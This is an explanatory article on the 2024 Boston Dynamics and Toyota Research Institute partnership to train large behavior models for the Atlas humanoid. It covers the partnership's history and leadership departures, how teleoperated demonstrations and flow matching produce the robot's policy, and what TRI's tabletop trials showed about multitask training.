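# The Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute partnership on large behavior models for the Atlas robot

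## What did the two organizations agree to do, and what became of the partnership?

On 16 October 2024, Boston Dynamics, an American company known for its walking robots, and Toyota Research Institute (TRI), a laboratory owned by the carmaker Toyota, announced a joint research project on Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot. Boston Dynamics would supply the robot and TRI its experience with large behavior models, which are neural networks that learn to move a robot from recorded examples of many different tasks. The two organizations wanted a general-purpose humanoid that could take up a new job without engineers programming each movement. They showed a working result in August 2025. Within a year, both researchers who had led the project had left their posts, and neither organization appears to have said publicly whether the agreement still stands.

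### The partners and the robot

Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean carmaker, has controlled Boston Dynamics for the whole life of the partnership. Marc Raibert founded the company in 1992, and Google later owned it before selling it to the Japanese investment group SoftBank, which sold control to Hyundai. When that sale closed in June 2021, Boston Dynamics (2021) put Hyundai's stake at 80 percent and the value of the whole company at $1.1 billion. Hyundai's later investments reduced SoftBank's share to 9.65 percent, and in July 2026 SoftBank used a contractual right to sell Hyundai the remainder. *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics* (Nam, 2026) lists the other large holders at that point as a joint investment firm of Hyundai Motor, Kia and Hyundai Mobis with 56.3 percent, Hyundai's executive chair Chung Euisun with 22.5 percent, and the affiliate Hyundai Glovis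 with 11.25 percent. Hyundai had not yet completed its internal procedures for the purchase that month.

TRI is a subsidiary of Toyota Motor Corporation (Silicon Republic, *Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research to develop ‘game-changing’ robotics*, 2024). Toyota set it up in 2016, with offices in Los Altos, California, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and it works on robots, materials, driving and artificial intelligence. The agreement linked two companies whose parents, Toyota and Hyundai, compete to sell cars. TRI named both carmakers in the headline of *Toyota Joins With Hyundai's Boston Dynamics on AI-Powered Robots*, a short notice of a Bloomberg interview about the project with TRI's chief executive Gill Pratt, its robotics head Russ Tedrake, and Aaron Saunders, then chief technology officer of Boston Dynamics.

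Atlas had been a hydraulic research machine for years. Boston Dynamics introduced an all-electric version in early 2024 and announced that same year, for the first time, that it meant to build a humanoid for sale. The agreement with TRI came only months after Atlas had stopped being purely a research project. The 2024 electric robot was a prototype. Boston Dynamics did not unveil the production model, which has a new four-fingered hand, until January 2026, so the joint result of August 2025 came from the prototype.

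### The terms of the art

A robot's *policy* is the rule that turns what it senses into what it does next. It can be anything from a few lines of code to a very large neural network. Engineers have traditionally built much of a walking robot's policy by hand, and one of their main tools is *model predictive control* (MPC). Many times a second, the software uses a physics model of the robot to plan the next moments of motion within set limits on things like balance and joint strength. It carries out the first small piece of the plan, measures where the robot ended up, and plans again. Engineers can read the limits because they wrote them. But MPC has no built-in representation of what a cardboard box is or which objects belong inside it.

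The learned alternative starts with *teleoperation*, in which an operator controls the robot remotely, here with a virtual-reality headset and trackers, while a computer records what the robot sensed at each moment and what the operator made it do. *Behavior cloning* turns those recordings into a policy. Training gives the network a recorded moment, compares the action it produces with the operator's, adjusts the network to narrow the gap, and repeats this across all the recordings. Because the only target is the operator's action, the network also learns to copy clumsy grasps unless someone removes them from the recordings first.

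A *large behavior model* (LBM) is a learned policy trained on many tasks at once. It takes in camera images, the robot's sensing of its own body and an instruction in ordinary language that specifies which task to perform, and it produces movements. In the partners' technical account, Boston Dynamics described the Atlas models as "end-to-end language-conditioned policies", where "end-to-end" means that one network covers the whole path from sensing to action. The name echoes "large language model", as does the hope that training on many tasks will let a robot learn the next one quickly.

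### The agreement of October 2024

That hope was the project's stated research hypothesis. Boston Dynamics' announcement, *New Joint Research Agreement Combines World-Leading Teams in Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), described a cycle of work in which researchers would have Atlas perform a range of tasks, through programmed commands and teleoperation, and collect data on its performance. They would use the data to train LBMs, then test the models on the physical robot and in simulation. The tests were meant to show that a robot with a broadly pre-trained model can quickly learn new skills, including ones that require dexterity and whole-body movement.

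Boston Dynamics brought a robot that could already use both arms and its whole body, and software for commanding it. TRI had done early work on diffusion policy, a method that generates robot movements using the technique behind image generators, and had helped develop open-source robot models and datasets. The partners described their contributions as equal. Scott Kuindersma, senior director of robotics research at Boston Dynamics, and Tedrake, vice president of robotics research at TRI and a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would lead the work together in the Boston area.

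Beyond the training cycle, the partners listed several research questions for the joint team, including how to train a humanoid and whether the models can use sensing from the whole body. The last item was "understanding human-robot interaction and safety/assurance cases to support these new capabilities." An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. Regulators and customers in aviation and other hazardous industries expect something similar, and a factory owner who plans to let a heavy humanoid work near people would have good reason to want one. The partners named safety as a research subject from the start but gave no method, milestone or date for it.

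The announcement also gave no duration or budget and did not specify who would own the resulting models. Without a published end date, an outsider cannot tell whether the agreement has lapsed or is continuing without public updates.

### The result, and a second partner

In August 2025, Toyota Research Institute and Boston Dynamics released a video in which a single large behavior model controlled Atlas's entire body, including its legs, through a series of packing, sorting and organizing tasks. They explicitly credited the work to their 2024 partnership.

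Five months later, on 5 January 2026, Boston Dynamics announced another partnership, with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The announcement, which did not mention TRI, said that the two companies would do joint research combining DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models with the new production Atlas, beginning with work in car manufacturing (Boston Dynamics, 2026). Alberto Rodriguez, who directs robot behavior for Atlas, said the company had needed a partner to help it establish "new kinds of visual-language-action models", which are networks that take in images and language and output robot actions. This is much like TRI's goal in the 2024 announcement, which was to build multi-task foundation models that respond to vision and language. The data also come from a similar source. Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, said at the January event that a robot can learn almost anything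 that people can consistently demonstrate by teleoperation.

Crowe (2026) reported in *Boston Dynamics, Google reunite on next-gen Atlas humanoid* that Boston Dynamics was still collaborating on AI with TRI and with the Robotics and AI Institute, a laboratory that Hyundai funds and Raibert directs. Boston Dynamics was evidently used to having more than one AI partner at a time, so the DeepMind deal may not have replaced its partnership with TRI. Crowe added that it was unclear how the deal would affect the older partnerships and that "changes may be coming."

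His report suggests a smaller role for TRI. Boston Dynamics had already committed every Atlas it would produce in 2026 to DeepMind and a Hyundai training center for Atlas, leaving none for TRI. This is weak evidence, because the joint team worked in the Boston area and could have kept using the prototypes or robots that stayed with Boston Dynamics. Still, if TRI had expected to be central to the next stage of Atlas, it would presumably have wanted some of the new machines.

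### The people leave

Saunders was the first of the project's public representatives to leave. He stepped down as Boston Dynamics' chief technology officer in November 2025 and became Google DeepMind's vice president of robotics hardware engineering. Semafor's *Google DeepMind hires Boston Dynamics CTO, deepens push into robotics* (2025) reported the hire on 21 November, about six weeks before Boston Dynamics and DeepMind announced their partnership.

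Robert Playter, the chief executive who had contributed a statement to the 2024 announcement, resigned on 10 February 2026 after more than thirty years at the company. Wessling (2026), in *Boston Dynamics CEO Robert Playter steps down*, reported that he planned to retire, that his last day would be 27 February, and that the chief financial officer, Amanda McMaster, would stand in. In his farewell message to staff, which the article reproduces, Playter listed a deeper "strategic partnership with Hyundai and Google DeepMind" among the year's achievements but did not name TRI. A farewell message need not list every agreement, so the omission is better evidence of what Playter thought important than of which agreements remained in force.

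Kuindersma's departure mattered more directly to the project but is less well documented. On 19 February 2026, Star News Korea (2026), whose English text spells his name "Quindersma", reported that he had announced he would leave on 27 February, the same day as Playter. A company directory, Komo's *Who are Boston Dynamics's decision-makers?*, instead lists him as leaving in January and expected at DeepMind in June. The February date is more reliable because the news report was written while he was still in the job. Only the directory mentions the move to DeepMind, so it remains unconfirmed.

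Accounts differ on why so many senior people left at once. Jones (2026), in *C-suite exodus at Boston Dynamics*, reported that the chief operating officer and the chief strategy officer had also left, along with other researchers and senior engineers. Former employees told her that the board had pushed executives out because the company's lead over competitors was narrowing, and that the company was under pressure to get working humanoids to Hyundai faster. Boston Dynamics was making about four Atlas robots a month at the time. A company spokesperson described the changes as preparation for mass manufacturing. The two accounts are compatible, and neither involves TRI. If the former employees are right, the departures resulted from a dispute over speed and production, and would probably have happened even without the Toyota partnership.

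### Walden Robotics

Meanwhile, TRI was turning its own work on LBMs into a business. In January 2026, the month of the DeepMind announcement, it spun out Walden Robotics, with Tedrake as co-founder and chief executive. He had by then become TRI's senior vice president of large behavior models, which The Robot Report (2026) lists as a former position.

Walden worked out of public view for half a year before launching on 15 July 2026 with $300 million in funding at a valuation of $1.1 billion. Hyundai's purchase of Boston Dynamics five years earlier had valued that company at the same figure. Toyota and the investment firm Deviation Capital led the round. MarkLines' *Walden Robotics ramps up with USD 300 million investment led by Toyota* lists three Toyota investors: the parent company, Toyota Invention Partners and a Toyota Ventures fund. Nvidia, Boeing and Samsung Ventures also invested.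 The founders came from TRI, MIT, Stanford and Amazon, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Samsung Ventures as Investor in $300M Financing Round*.

Walden builds its own robots, with humanoid upper bodies on wheels, and runs them on LBMs. The Next Web's *Walden Robotics launches with $300M, and its factory humanoids have no legs* reported that the robots had been working in a Toyota plant in North America since February. Toyota is now providing money and a factory floor to a company that could compete with Atlas for industrial customers and is run by a former co-leader of the research on Atlas. That gives Toyota less reason to help a Hyundai company improve its humanoid, but it does not show that Toyota stopped helping. TRI still exists apart from Walden, and it is unclear whether any part of the 2024 agreement passed to the new company.

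### Where the partnership stands

Boston Dynamics went without a permanent chief executive until 6 October 2026, when it named Rohit Prasad, formerly Amazon's head scientist for AI and its Alexa voice assistant. He took over the next day. Pearl (2026) pointed out in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* that his background is mainly in AI, with little in robotics. He inherits a plan to manufacture 30,000 humanoids by 2028, about 25,000 of them for the group's own car factories. He may have to decide how a research agreement with a rival carmaker's laboratory fits into that plan, if his predecessors have not already done so.

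As of early December 2026, neither side appears to have said publicly that the agreement has been renewed, ended or allowed to lapse. The last clear report that it was active is Crowe's, from 5 January 2026. That report came after Saunders had left but before Playter and Kuindersma did, and before Walden was publicly known, so it doesn't show whether the partnership continued after those events. Four of the five people who led the project or spoke for it in October 2024 had left their posts by the end of February 2026. The available record doesn't show that Pratt, the fifth, had left. Other researchers at both organizations may have continued the work, or the partnership may have wound down without an announcement.

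## How does the learned model control Atlas, and what is still engineered by hand?

In the August 2025 demonstration, a neural network specified where Atlas's hands, feet and torso should go. Engineers used to work out these targets separately for each behavior. An engineered controller almost certainly still turned the targets into balanced movement. The announcement described the model as directly controlling the whole robot, which is fairly accurate for the choice of targets but not for the control of the motors.

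### The older method

The hydraulic Atlas that ran obstacle courses relied on motions that engineers had prepared in advance. Boston Dynamics' *Flipping the Script with Atlas* explains that engineers gave the robot an approximate map of the course and specified which stunt to perform at each obstacle. A depth camera measured the surroundings 15 times a second, and software picked out the flat faces of boxes and ramps. If someone had moved a box half a meter, Atlas could still find it and jump to it, but the robot stopped if the box had moved much further.

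Each jump or vault came from a library of template motions. Engineers made the templates with trajectory optimization, which searches for a way to achieve a movement goal within physical limits such as motor strength. While the robot ran, MPC adjusted the template's forces, posture and timing to fit the real obstacle. A template for jumping off a 40-centimeter platform would also work for a 52-centimeter one. But MPC could adjust a template only so much, so going straight from a fast forward jog into a backflip would have failed.

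Handling objects took more preparation. According to Boston Dynamics' *Picking Up Momentum*, the parkour controller used a very simple model of the robot, based on its total center of mass and inertia. For lifting and throwing, engineers expanded the model to cover every joint and added an explicit model of the object in the robot's hands. The controller could then plan for Atlas to lean back slightly before picking up something heavy. For a throw of a 7.8-kilogram tool bag onto a scaffold, the engineers supplied two reference motions, a standard 180-degree jump and a path for the bag through the air, and MPC combined them into one movement.

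This worked because a tool bag has a known mass and someone could draw its path. *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*, a Boston Dynamics article about its four-legged robot Spot, says that MPC works well when engineers can express the robot's situation and goals as objectives and constraints in an optimization problem. It is hard to see how anyone could express "spread the tablecloth" that way, since the cloth can take countless shapes, each requiring a different next move.

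### From demonstrations to a policy

The joint project replaced the motion library with recordings of people controlling the robot to do the tasks. The work broadly followed the cycle planned in 2024. Boston Dynamics divides it into four steps: operators collect demonstrations; the team reviews, labels and filters them; engineers train one network on the data from all the tasks; and they test the network on a set of tasks. The team uses the results to decide which demonstrations to collect next and which changes to the network to keep.

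Training one network on all the data is the biggest departure from the template library, where each new motion was a separate item. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by TRI's LBM team, gives the usual reason for pooling tasks, which is that policies trained on demonstrations of a single task tend to fail when the task or surroundings vary. The Atlas team also pooled data across robots, using recordings from the full humanoid, the Atlas Manipulation Test Stand (MTS), and a TRI dataset called Ramen. The MTS is a fixed upper half of Atlas, without legs, used to study handling tasks. It has the same upper-body hardware and software as the humanoid, so a grasp recorded on one can help train a policy for the other.

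Early versions of the policy could not cope when a part fell on the floor or a bin lid closed. Operators recorded demonstrations of the robot recovering from such events, engineers retrained the network, and the new version could respond to them. According to Boston Dynamics, this took no changes to the algorithm or the engineering.

In announcing the result, Toyota Research Institute (2025) said that developers could now add capabilities "without writing a single new line of code." That is believable for a task that an operator can demonstrate with the existing equipment, but engineers still have to develop the equipment itself. For example, they had to extend the teleoperation system when the team wanted Atlas to take steps during a task.

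### How operators record a demonstration

The operator wears a virtual-reality headset that shows a stereoscopic view from the cameras in Atlas's head, adjusted to the operator's viewpoint. Overlays in the headset and vibrations in the hand controllers convey the robot's state, its current targets and its sensor readings. The operator's movements map one to one to the robot's, so when the operator's hand moves a centimeter, the robot's hand does too. Boston Dynamics says this mapping is especially intuitive for tasks that need both hands.

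The first version of the teleoperation system tracked the headset, the two hand controllers and one point on the operator's chest. This let Atlas crouch to the floor or reach a high shelf, but its feet had to stay in place. The team then put a tracker on each of the operator's feet and extended the software so that Atlas matched the operator's stance, intention to step and support polygon (the area of floor enclosed by the feet). A standing robot topples if its weight moves too far outside that area, so foot placement determines how far the hands can safely reach. To take items out of a low tote, for instance, the operator had to stand with feet wide apart and knees bent so that Atlas could get its hands inside without hitting the tote.

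The headset view also affects what the network can learn. If an operator could see behind a box and the robot could not, the recordings would include movements that the network could not reliably predict from the robot's view. Boston Dynamics says that its operators have the same information as the policy. The match does not look exact, because operators also received tactile feedback, which is not on the company's list of policy inputs. The team named gripper force control with tactile feedback as a direction for later research.

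Operators could use the same headset and software with a simulated Atlas. The team trained on those recordings together with the physical ones.

### What goes into the policy and what comes out

The policy takes as input head-camera images at 30 frames a second, a language prompt, and proprioception, which is the robot's sensing of its own joint positions and posture. It uses a short history of observations, which can show whether something is moving as well as where it is.

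These inputs go into a diffusion transformer with 450 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A transformer is the type of network behind modern language models. "Diffusion" refers to a way of producing an output by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. Here the output is an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the network predicts all at once. Each action contains:

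- a pose, meaning a position and an orientation, for each hand, each foot and the torso;
- the yaw of the neck, which turns the head left or right;
- joint positions for the two grippers, which have seven degrees of freedom each.

Each pose takes at least six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, so the five poses take at least 30. The neck takes one more, and the grippers take 14 if the policy commands every joint in them. That makes at least 45 numbers per action and 2,160 per chunk of 48 actions. The policy also predicts when the robot should carry out each action.

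The design made it easy to add walking. Boston Dynamics says the team could reuse its networks for a stationary Atlas by extending the set of actions.

### How flow matching produces the actions

A simpler network could output the 2,160 numbers directly and be trained to minimize their squared distance from the operator's actions. This goes wrong when there are two good ways to do something. If operators pick up a part with the left hand half the time and the right hand the other half, the prediction with the lowest average error is a blend of the two motions, which may not pick up the part.

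The Atlas team instead trained its network with flow matching, which teaches a network to turn random noise into a plausible output by learning the direction from one to the other. Boston Dynamics names the method but does not give a formula, so the equations below are the common general form and may differ in detail from what runs on Atlas.

Let *a* be an action chunk from a demonstration, *z* a chunk of pure random noise of the same size, and *t* a number between 0 and 1. Training mixes the two:

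x = (1 − t) · z + t · a

At t = 0 the mixture *x* is all noise, and at t = 1 it is the operator's actions. The straight line from the noise to the actions has the direction a − z. The network, written *v*, receives the mixture, the value of *t* and the robot's observations *o* (here the images, proprioception and prompt). Training adjusts it to make this average error as small as possible:

Loss = average of ‖ v(x, t, o) − (a − z) ‖²

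Suppose that for one number in the chunk, such as the value for a gripper joint, the noise value is 2.0, the operator's value is 0.5 and t is 0.4. The mixture is then 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.4, and the correct direction is 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5. Following that direction for the remaining 0.6 of the way gives 1.4 + 0.6 × (−1.5) = 0.5, the operator's value.

When the robot is working there is no operator's value to aim for. The computer draws fresh noise, asks the network for a direction, moves the chunk a small step that way and repeats until *t* reaches 1:

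new x = x + (step size) · v(x, t, o)

This handles the two-handed case because the direction depends on the half-formed chunk's current position. Near the start, the network points somewhere between the left-hand and right-hand solutions. Once the random starting point has carried the chunk a little toward one of them, the network steers it there, because most training examples that passed through that region ended at that solution. Different noise can therefore lead to a different valid grasp in the same situation. More steps generally give a more accurate result but take longer. Boston Dynamics has not published how many steps Atlas uses or how long they take.

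### How quickly the policy can react

The policy predicts actions in chunks of 48, spaced a thirtieth of a second apart, so each chunk covers 1.6 seconds. The robot generally carries out 24 of these actions over 0.8 seconds before switching to a newly predicted chunk. The other 24 could guide the robot while the computer prepares the next chunk, though Boston Dynamics does not say whether it uses them this way.

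If a bin lid falls shut just after the cameras take the last image used for a prediction, the current chunk cannot reflect the change. The robot continues with the old plan for about 0.8 seconds, plus the time needed to compute the next chunk. If the lid falls at a random point in the cycle, the average delay is about 0.4 seconds plus computing time. A part that slips from a gripper one meter above the floor lands in about 0.45 seconds, so the policy will often react only after it has landed.

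The delay applies only to the network. The controller beneath it measures the robot's state and replans much more often, so Atlas can correct its balance after a push without waiting for the next chunk.

The policy predicts a time for each action, so engineers can speed up the robot by compressing those times, without retraining the policy. The table shows the arithmetic for double speed, assuming the robot still carries out 24 actions per chunk.

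| | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Time between actions | 33 milliseconds | 17 milliseconds |
| Time covered by 48 actions | 1.6 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Time to carry out 24 actions | 0.8 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| New chunks needed per second | 1.25 | 2.5 |

At double speed, the longest wait before a reaction falls to about 0.4 seconds plus computing time. The computing time does not shrink. If it were 0.1 seconds, for example, its share of the longest delay would rise from 11 percent at normal speed to 20 percent at double speed. The robot also travels the same distance along its path between chunks, so it gets no more chances to correct a reach that is going wrong. A swinging part still swings at its usual rate, which may no longer suit the timing that the network copied from the operator. Boston Dynamics reports that policies usually tolerated some acceleration but that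 the physics of a task can rule it out.

### Does one model directly control the entire robot?

Toyota Research Institute wrote that a single large behavior model has "direct control of the entire robot" and treats the hands and feet almost identically. It said earlier humanoids typically used one system for walking and balancing and another for the arms.

In a system that controls the arms and legs separately, the arm software might send a command to move the robot half a meter to the left, and the walking software would choose the footsteps. The Atlas network outputs the foot poses itself, in the same chunk as the hand poses, so it can learn from operators to pair a low reach with a wide stance.

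Calling the network's control "direct" is harder to defend. According to Boston Dynamics, the network uses the same control interface as the teleoperation system, which the company built on its MPC software. A foot pose from the network therefore takes the place of the reading from an operator's foot tracker. Boston Dynamics does not say what happens behind the interface when the robot works autonomously, but the same controller probably runs then too. The list of outputs also suggests this. It includes no knee, hip or elbow angles and no motor forces, so some other software has to compute them.

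When Atlas takes a part from a low bin, the network specifies the wide stance, the lowered torso, the position of the hand and when the gripper closes. MPC works out how the knees and hips should bend, how hard each foot should push on the floor and how to shift the robot's weight before a foot lifts. It also keeps the limbs from hitting one another. If the network outputs a reach that would tip the robot over, the controller has to compromise. On the hydraulic Atlas, Boston Dynamics had MPC trade the accuracy of an object's position against balance, and a similar compromise here would leave the hand short of its target until the next chunk.

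Balance and self-collision avoidance depend on both the network and the controller. The controller keeps the robot upright, but the network can make that much harder by placing a foot badly. Boston Dynamics credits the control system with avoiding self-collisions in one passage and lists the same ability among the policy's strengths in another. Both can be true, since the network learned from demonstrations in which the controller was already preventing collisions. Engineers can still set limits in the controller, which matters for safety.

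The long workshop task in the demonstration had three parts, and the policy began each one when it received a new language prompt. The network carried out each part, but a person or another program outside both layers had to decide when to move on to the next.

### Reinforcement learning enters the lower layer

MPC depends on the accuracy of its model of the robot, and Boston Dynamics has said that an inaccurate model usually makes Atlas fall over. Reinforcement learning is another way to control the body. A policy improves by trial and error in simulation, where it receives a numerical reward for good results. In February 2025, six months before the demonstration with TRI, Boston Dynamics announced an agreement with the Robotics and AI Institute to use this method on the electric Atlas. According to Boston Dynamics' *Atlas Evolution from Research Robot to Industrial Humanoid*, the company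 trained Atlas's behaviors that year with a mixture of reinforcement learning in simulation and teleoperated demonstrations.

By May 2026 the production Atlas could squat, pick up a small refrigerator and carry it across a room using a policy trained this way. Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi explain in *Training a Humanoid Robot for Hard Work* that engineers started from a simple animation of the lift and rewarded the policy for staying close to it while holding the refrigerator steady. Atlas practiced for millions of simulated hours while the software pushed and pulled the robot and its load and varied conditions such as the refrigerator's weight and floor friction. The policy trained with loads of 50 to 70 pounds (23 to 32 kilograms), and the physical robot later carried more than 100 pounds (45 kilograms).

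Rodriguez and colleagues also argued that the leading policies trained on demonstrations rely too heavily on constant camera feedback, make contact mostly with the fingers and handle mainly light objects. The refrigerator policy adjusted to its load through proprioception, but it performed only one lift. Reinforcement learning had moved the engineers' manual work from the controller to the training, where they still made the animation, chose the rewards and decided what to vary in simulation.

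A wheeled version of Atlas, which Boston Dynamics showed on 9 November 2026, combined classical model-based motor control for basic stability with whole-body reinforcement learning for adapting to events, according to a passage from The Robot Report quoted in Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics Adds Wheels to Atlas Humanoid* (2026). Andy Wu, a controls engineer, mounted scooter rims on the robot's existing ankle motors. In the simulator, he replaced each foot with a wheel and treated the wheel as an ankle that can spin without limit. The robot then learned its new movements in simulation before performing them in the real world.

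The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026) reports that Atlas landed the jump on its first attempt. Wu said he was "pleasantly surprised" that Atlas had learned in training to roll on its wheels during a sideways dash, which an engineer writing a template would have had to think of beforehand. The video shows only the combined system, so it cannot establish The Robot Report's claim that the combination is more agile than either method alone. That would require testing the same maneuvers under each method separately. Boston Dynamics describes the wheeled robot as a research platform and has no plans to sell it.

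The refrigerator lift and the wheeled experiment show how whole-body control has changed, but neither appears to have involved a large behavior model, so they don't show which controller would now carry out the commands of a model like TRI's. In an interview with Koetsier in *Boston Dynamics*, Rodriguez described Atlas's software as two systems: "physical intelligence" for balance, agility and physical skill, and "reasoning intelligence" for working out the steps of a task. Under that division, a learned policy could send commands to a learned controller. Boston Dynamics has not said whether its demonstration-trained policies still send commands to MPC or now send them to a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

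## What do the demonstrations and trials show?

The August 2025 video shows that one learned model could control Atlas through a long task that combined stepping, crouching and handling parts. It doesn't show how often the model succeeded, and neither partner appears to have published a success rate for Atlas since. The best measurements of large behavior models come from a separate TRI study, which used pairs of robot arms mounted at a table. In that study, training on many tasks helped mainly when the model also received extra training on the task being tested, and the benefit was clearest when conditions changed.

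### The workshop video

The partners released the video on 20 August 2025. In it, Atlas puts away parts of the four-legged robot Spot. The job has three stages, and a new language prompt starts each one:

1. Atlas takes Spot legs from a cart, folds them and places them on a shelf.
2. It takes face plates from the cart, pulls out a bin on the bottom shelf and puts the plates inside.
3. Once the cart is empty, it turns to a blue bin behind it and moves the remaining parts, a handful at a time, into a tilt truck (a wheeled tub).

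Toyota (2025) describes researchers closing the lid of a box and sliding the box across the floor while Atlas is working, so that the robot has to adjust. The footage of the full sequence is uncut, and T3's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot shows us how our future machine overlords could* noted that it plays in real time, whereas earlier videos of intricate robot movements were often sped up.

An uncut video of all three stages is better evidence than three separate clips, because it shows one attempt rather than the best moments of several. If each stage succeeded 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three would succeed in a row only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). But the team could still choose which run to release. If the model finished the whole job only one time in five, five attempts would still give a 67 percent chance of at least one complete run.

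The video is also a weak test of whether the prompts determine what the robot does. When the second prompt arrives, the legs are on the shelf and the face plates are still on the cart, so the model might be able to infer the next task from the scene alone. A stricter test would give the robot different instructions in the same scene. TRI built many of its simulated tasks that way, but the partners have not described such a test on Atlas.

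Boston Dynamics' account of the Atlas work gives neither success rates nor the number of attempts. The partners probably have the success rates, since Boston Dynamics says that the team evaluates each policy on a suite of tasks and calls confident measurement of which policy is better "the key ingredient to making steady progress".

### How Atlas learned to recover

Atlas's responses to the closed lid and to dropped parts are the most lifelike thing in the video, and they are easy to overinterpret. T3 wrote that Atlas could now "think and move adaptively". Toyota Research Institute's *This Robot Only Needs a Single AI Model to Master Humanlike Movements*, a notice about Will Knight's story in WIRED, emphasized the single model.

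Early versions of the policy could not recover from a dropped part until the team retrained them on demonstrations of recoveries. If operators never drop a part, their recordings give the network no example of what to do when one falls. Boston Dynamics says the retrained policies estimate the state of the world from the robot's sensors and react "purely through the experiences observed in training".

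Operators demonstrated these recoveries, so "emergent" is the wrong word for them if it means a skill that nobody trained. Boston Dynamics uses the word only for a goal, writing that general policies bring the team closer to "unlocking emergent behaviors". The network must still generalize somewhat, because a dropped part never lands in quite the same place twice and the network has to adapt the demonstrated recovery to the new position. To show broader generalization, the team would have to disturb the robot in a way that no operator had demonstrated and report how often it recovered.

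TechTalks' *Why the boring new video of Boston Dynamics Atlas is a big* (2025) instead credited much of the model's robustness to data from other robots, saying the training mixture included part of Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of recordings from many laboratories and 22 types of robot. This may be right, but Boston Dynamics lists only "TRI Ramen data" alongside its own recordings. That could mean either TRI's whole training mixture, which TRI calls "Ramen" and which includes a selection from Open X-Embodiment, or only the portion TRI collected itself, which it calls "TRI-Ramen". Neither partner has published a comparison of Atlas policies trained with and without the other robots' data. The recovery demonstrations are the better-supported explanation for how the model handles dropped parts and closed lids.

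### Rope, cloth and a car tire

The team studied dozens of other tasks, many of them on the legless Atlas MTS. With a single language-conditioned policy, the MTS could tie a rope, flip a barstool, unfurl and spread a tablecloth, and handle a 22-pound (10-kilogram) car tire. Handling the tire tests strength and two-handed coordination but not balance, because the MTS cannot fall over.

This range of tasks supports the claim that the same training procedure works for rigid and soft objects without special engineering for each. Boston Dynamics draws a much broader conclusion, that "if you can demonstrate it, the robot can learn it." But in TRI's own trials, the trained policies usually failed to finish some tasks even after operators had demonstrated them hundreds of times.

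The team also found that it could run trained policies at 1.5 to 2 times the speed of the demonstrations "without significantly affecting policy performance", on both the MTS and the full Atlas. This is useful because operators wearing a headset tend to work slowly, and a factory would want the robot to work faster. The company's video compares normal, double and triple speed, but the team claims little loss only up to double speed. It gives no numbers to support this claim, and a moderate loss is easy to miss. For example, a test with 50 attempts at each speed would usually fail to detect a drop in the true success rate from 80 to 70 percent.

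### TRI's trials on tabletop arms

TRI published its controlled study, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, in July 2025, a month before the Atlas video. The study used pairs of Franka arms rather than Atlas. The arms, a common research model, were fixed at a table and had simple two-fingered grippers.

The researchers first trained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. Roughly 1,150 hours came from Open X-Embodiment and 468 from operators teleoperating TRI's own arms. The rest came from simulation and from handheld grippers that people used without a robot. For each test task, the researchers then compared three policies:

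- a single-task policy, trained from scratch on demonstrations of that task alone;
- the broadly trained model as it was;
- the same model after *fine-tuning*, which means further training on demonstrations of that one task.

The researchers ran 1,800 physical *rollouts*, or complete attempts at a task, and more than 47,000 simulated ones. They ran 50 rollouts per policy for each task and condition in physical tests, and about 200 in simulation. The operator of a physical trial did not know which policy was controlling the arms. For each starting layout, the policies ran in random order, and the operator reset the objects before each rollout by matching the live camera view to a stored picture. This prevented the operator from favoring one policy with easier layouts, even unconsciously.

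Some trials added a *distribution shift*, a difference between the training and test conditions. In the physical trials, the shift came from unfamiliar objects and clutter, or from using a robot station that had supplied none of the fine-tuning data. In simulation, it came from changes to conditions such as lighting, textures and camera settings.

Evaluators recorded whether each rollout succeeded and, for long tasks, how many milestones it passed. Other staff rechecked about 27 percent of the physical rollouts and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3 percent of those they checked. The study, by Barreiros, Beaulieu, Bhat and others, later appeared in *Science Robotics*. The researchers released the individual outcomes behind most of the results in *Data from* (2026), so outsiders can redo the statistical analysis.

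### What broad training bought

On tasks included in the broad training, the fine-tuned model beat the single-task policy overall, both in simulation and on the physical arms. Its advantage on individual tasks was modest under normal conditions. It did better by a statistically reliable margin on 3 of 16 simulated tasks and worse on one. Under distribution shift, it did better on 10 of the 16 and again worse on one. A plausible reason is that a single-task policy is trained on one kind of scene, so a change of lighting or tabletop takes it outside its training data.

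The physical success rates for two of these tasks show how much the benefit can vary. Each rate comes from 50 rollouts under normal conditions.

| Task | Single-task policy | Broad model, no fine-tuning | Broad model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a kiwi in the center of the table | 44% | 20% | 82% |
| Turn a mug right side up | 84% | 56% | 88% |

Broad training nearly doubled the success rate on the kiwi task, which had only 49 demonstrations. On the mug task, which had 490, the fine-tuned model succeeded only two more times in 50 attempts, a difference that could easily be chance. Two tasks are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the study's wider finding that broad training helps most when there are few demonstrations of the task itself.

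Without fine-tuning, the broad model had little or no advantage over single-task policies. In eight physical comparisons, spanning normal and shifted conditions, it never reliably beat them and did worse in three. In simulation under normal conditions, it did better on three tasks and worse on four. The researchers partly attribute these results to the model's small language component, which often failed to steer the robot to the requested task. They also later found that a coding error had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. In a smaller simulated test, fixing the error made little difference under normal conditions but improved results under shifted ones.

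A fine-tuned model needed a third to a fifth as much data on a new task to match a policy trained from scratch. The result was stronger for one physical task, setting a breakfast tray. A model fine-tuned on 15 percent of the 229 demonstrations, or about 34, got further through the task than a single-task policy trained on all of them. These savings do not count the 1,700 hours of broad training. A laboratory that wanted a robot for one job would therefore do better to record more demonstrations of that job, but broad training makes sense for developers who expect to teach a robot many jobs, as Boston Dynamics and TRI wanted to do with Atlas.

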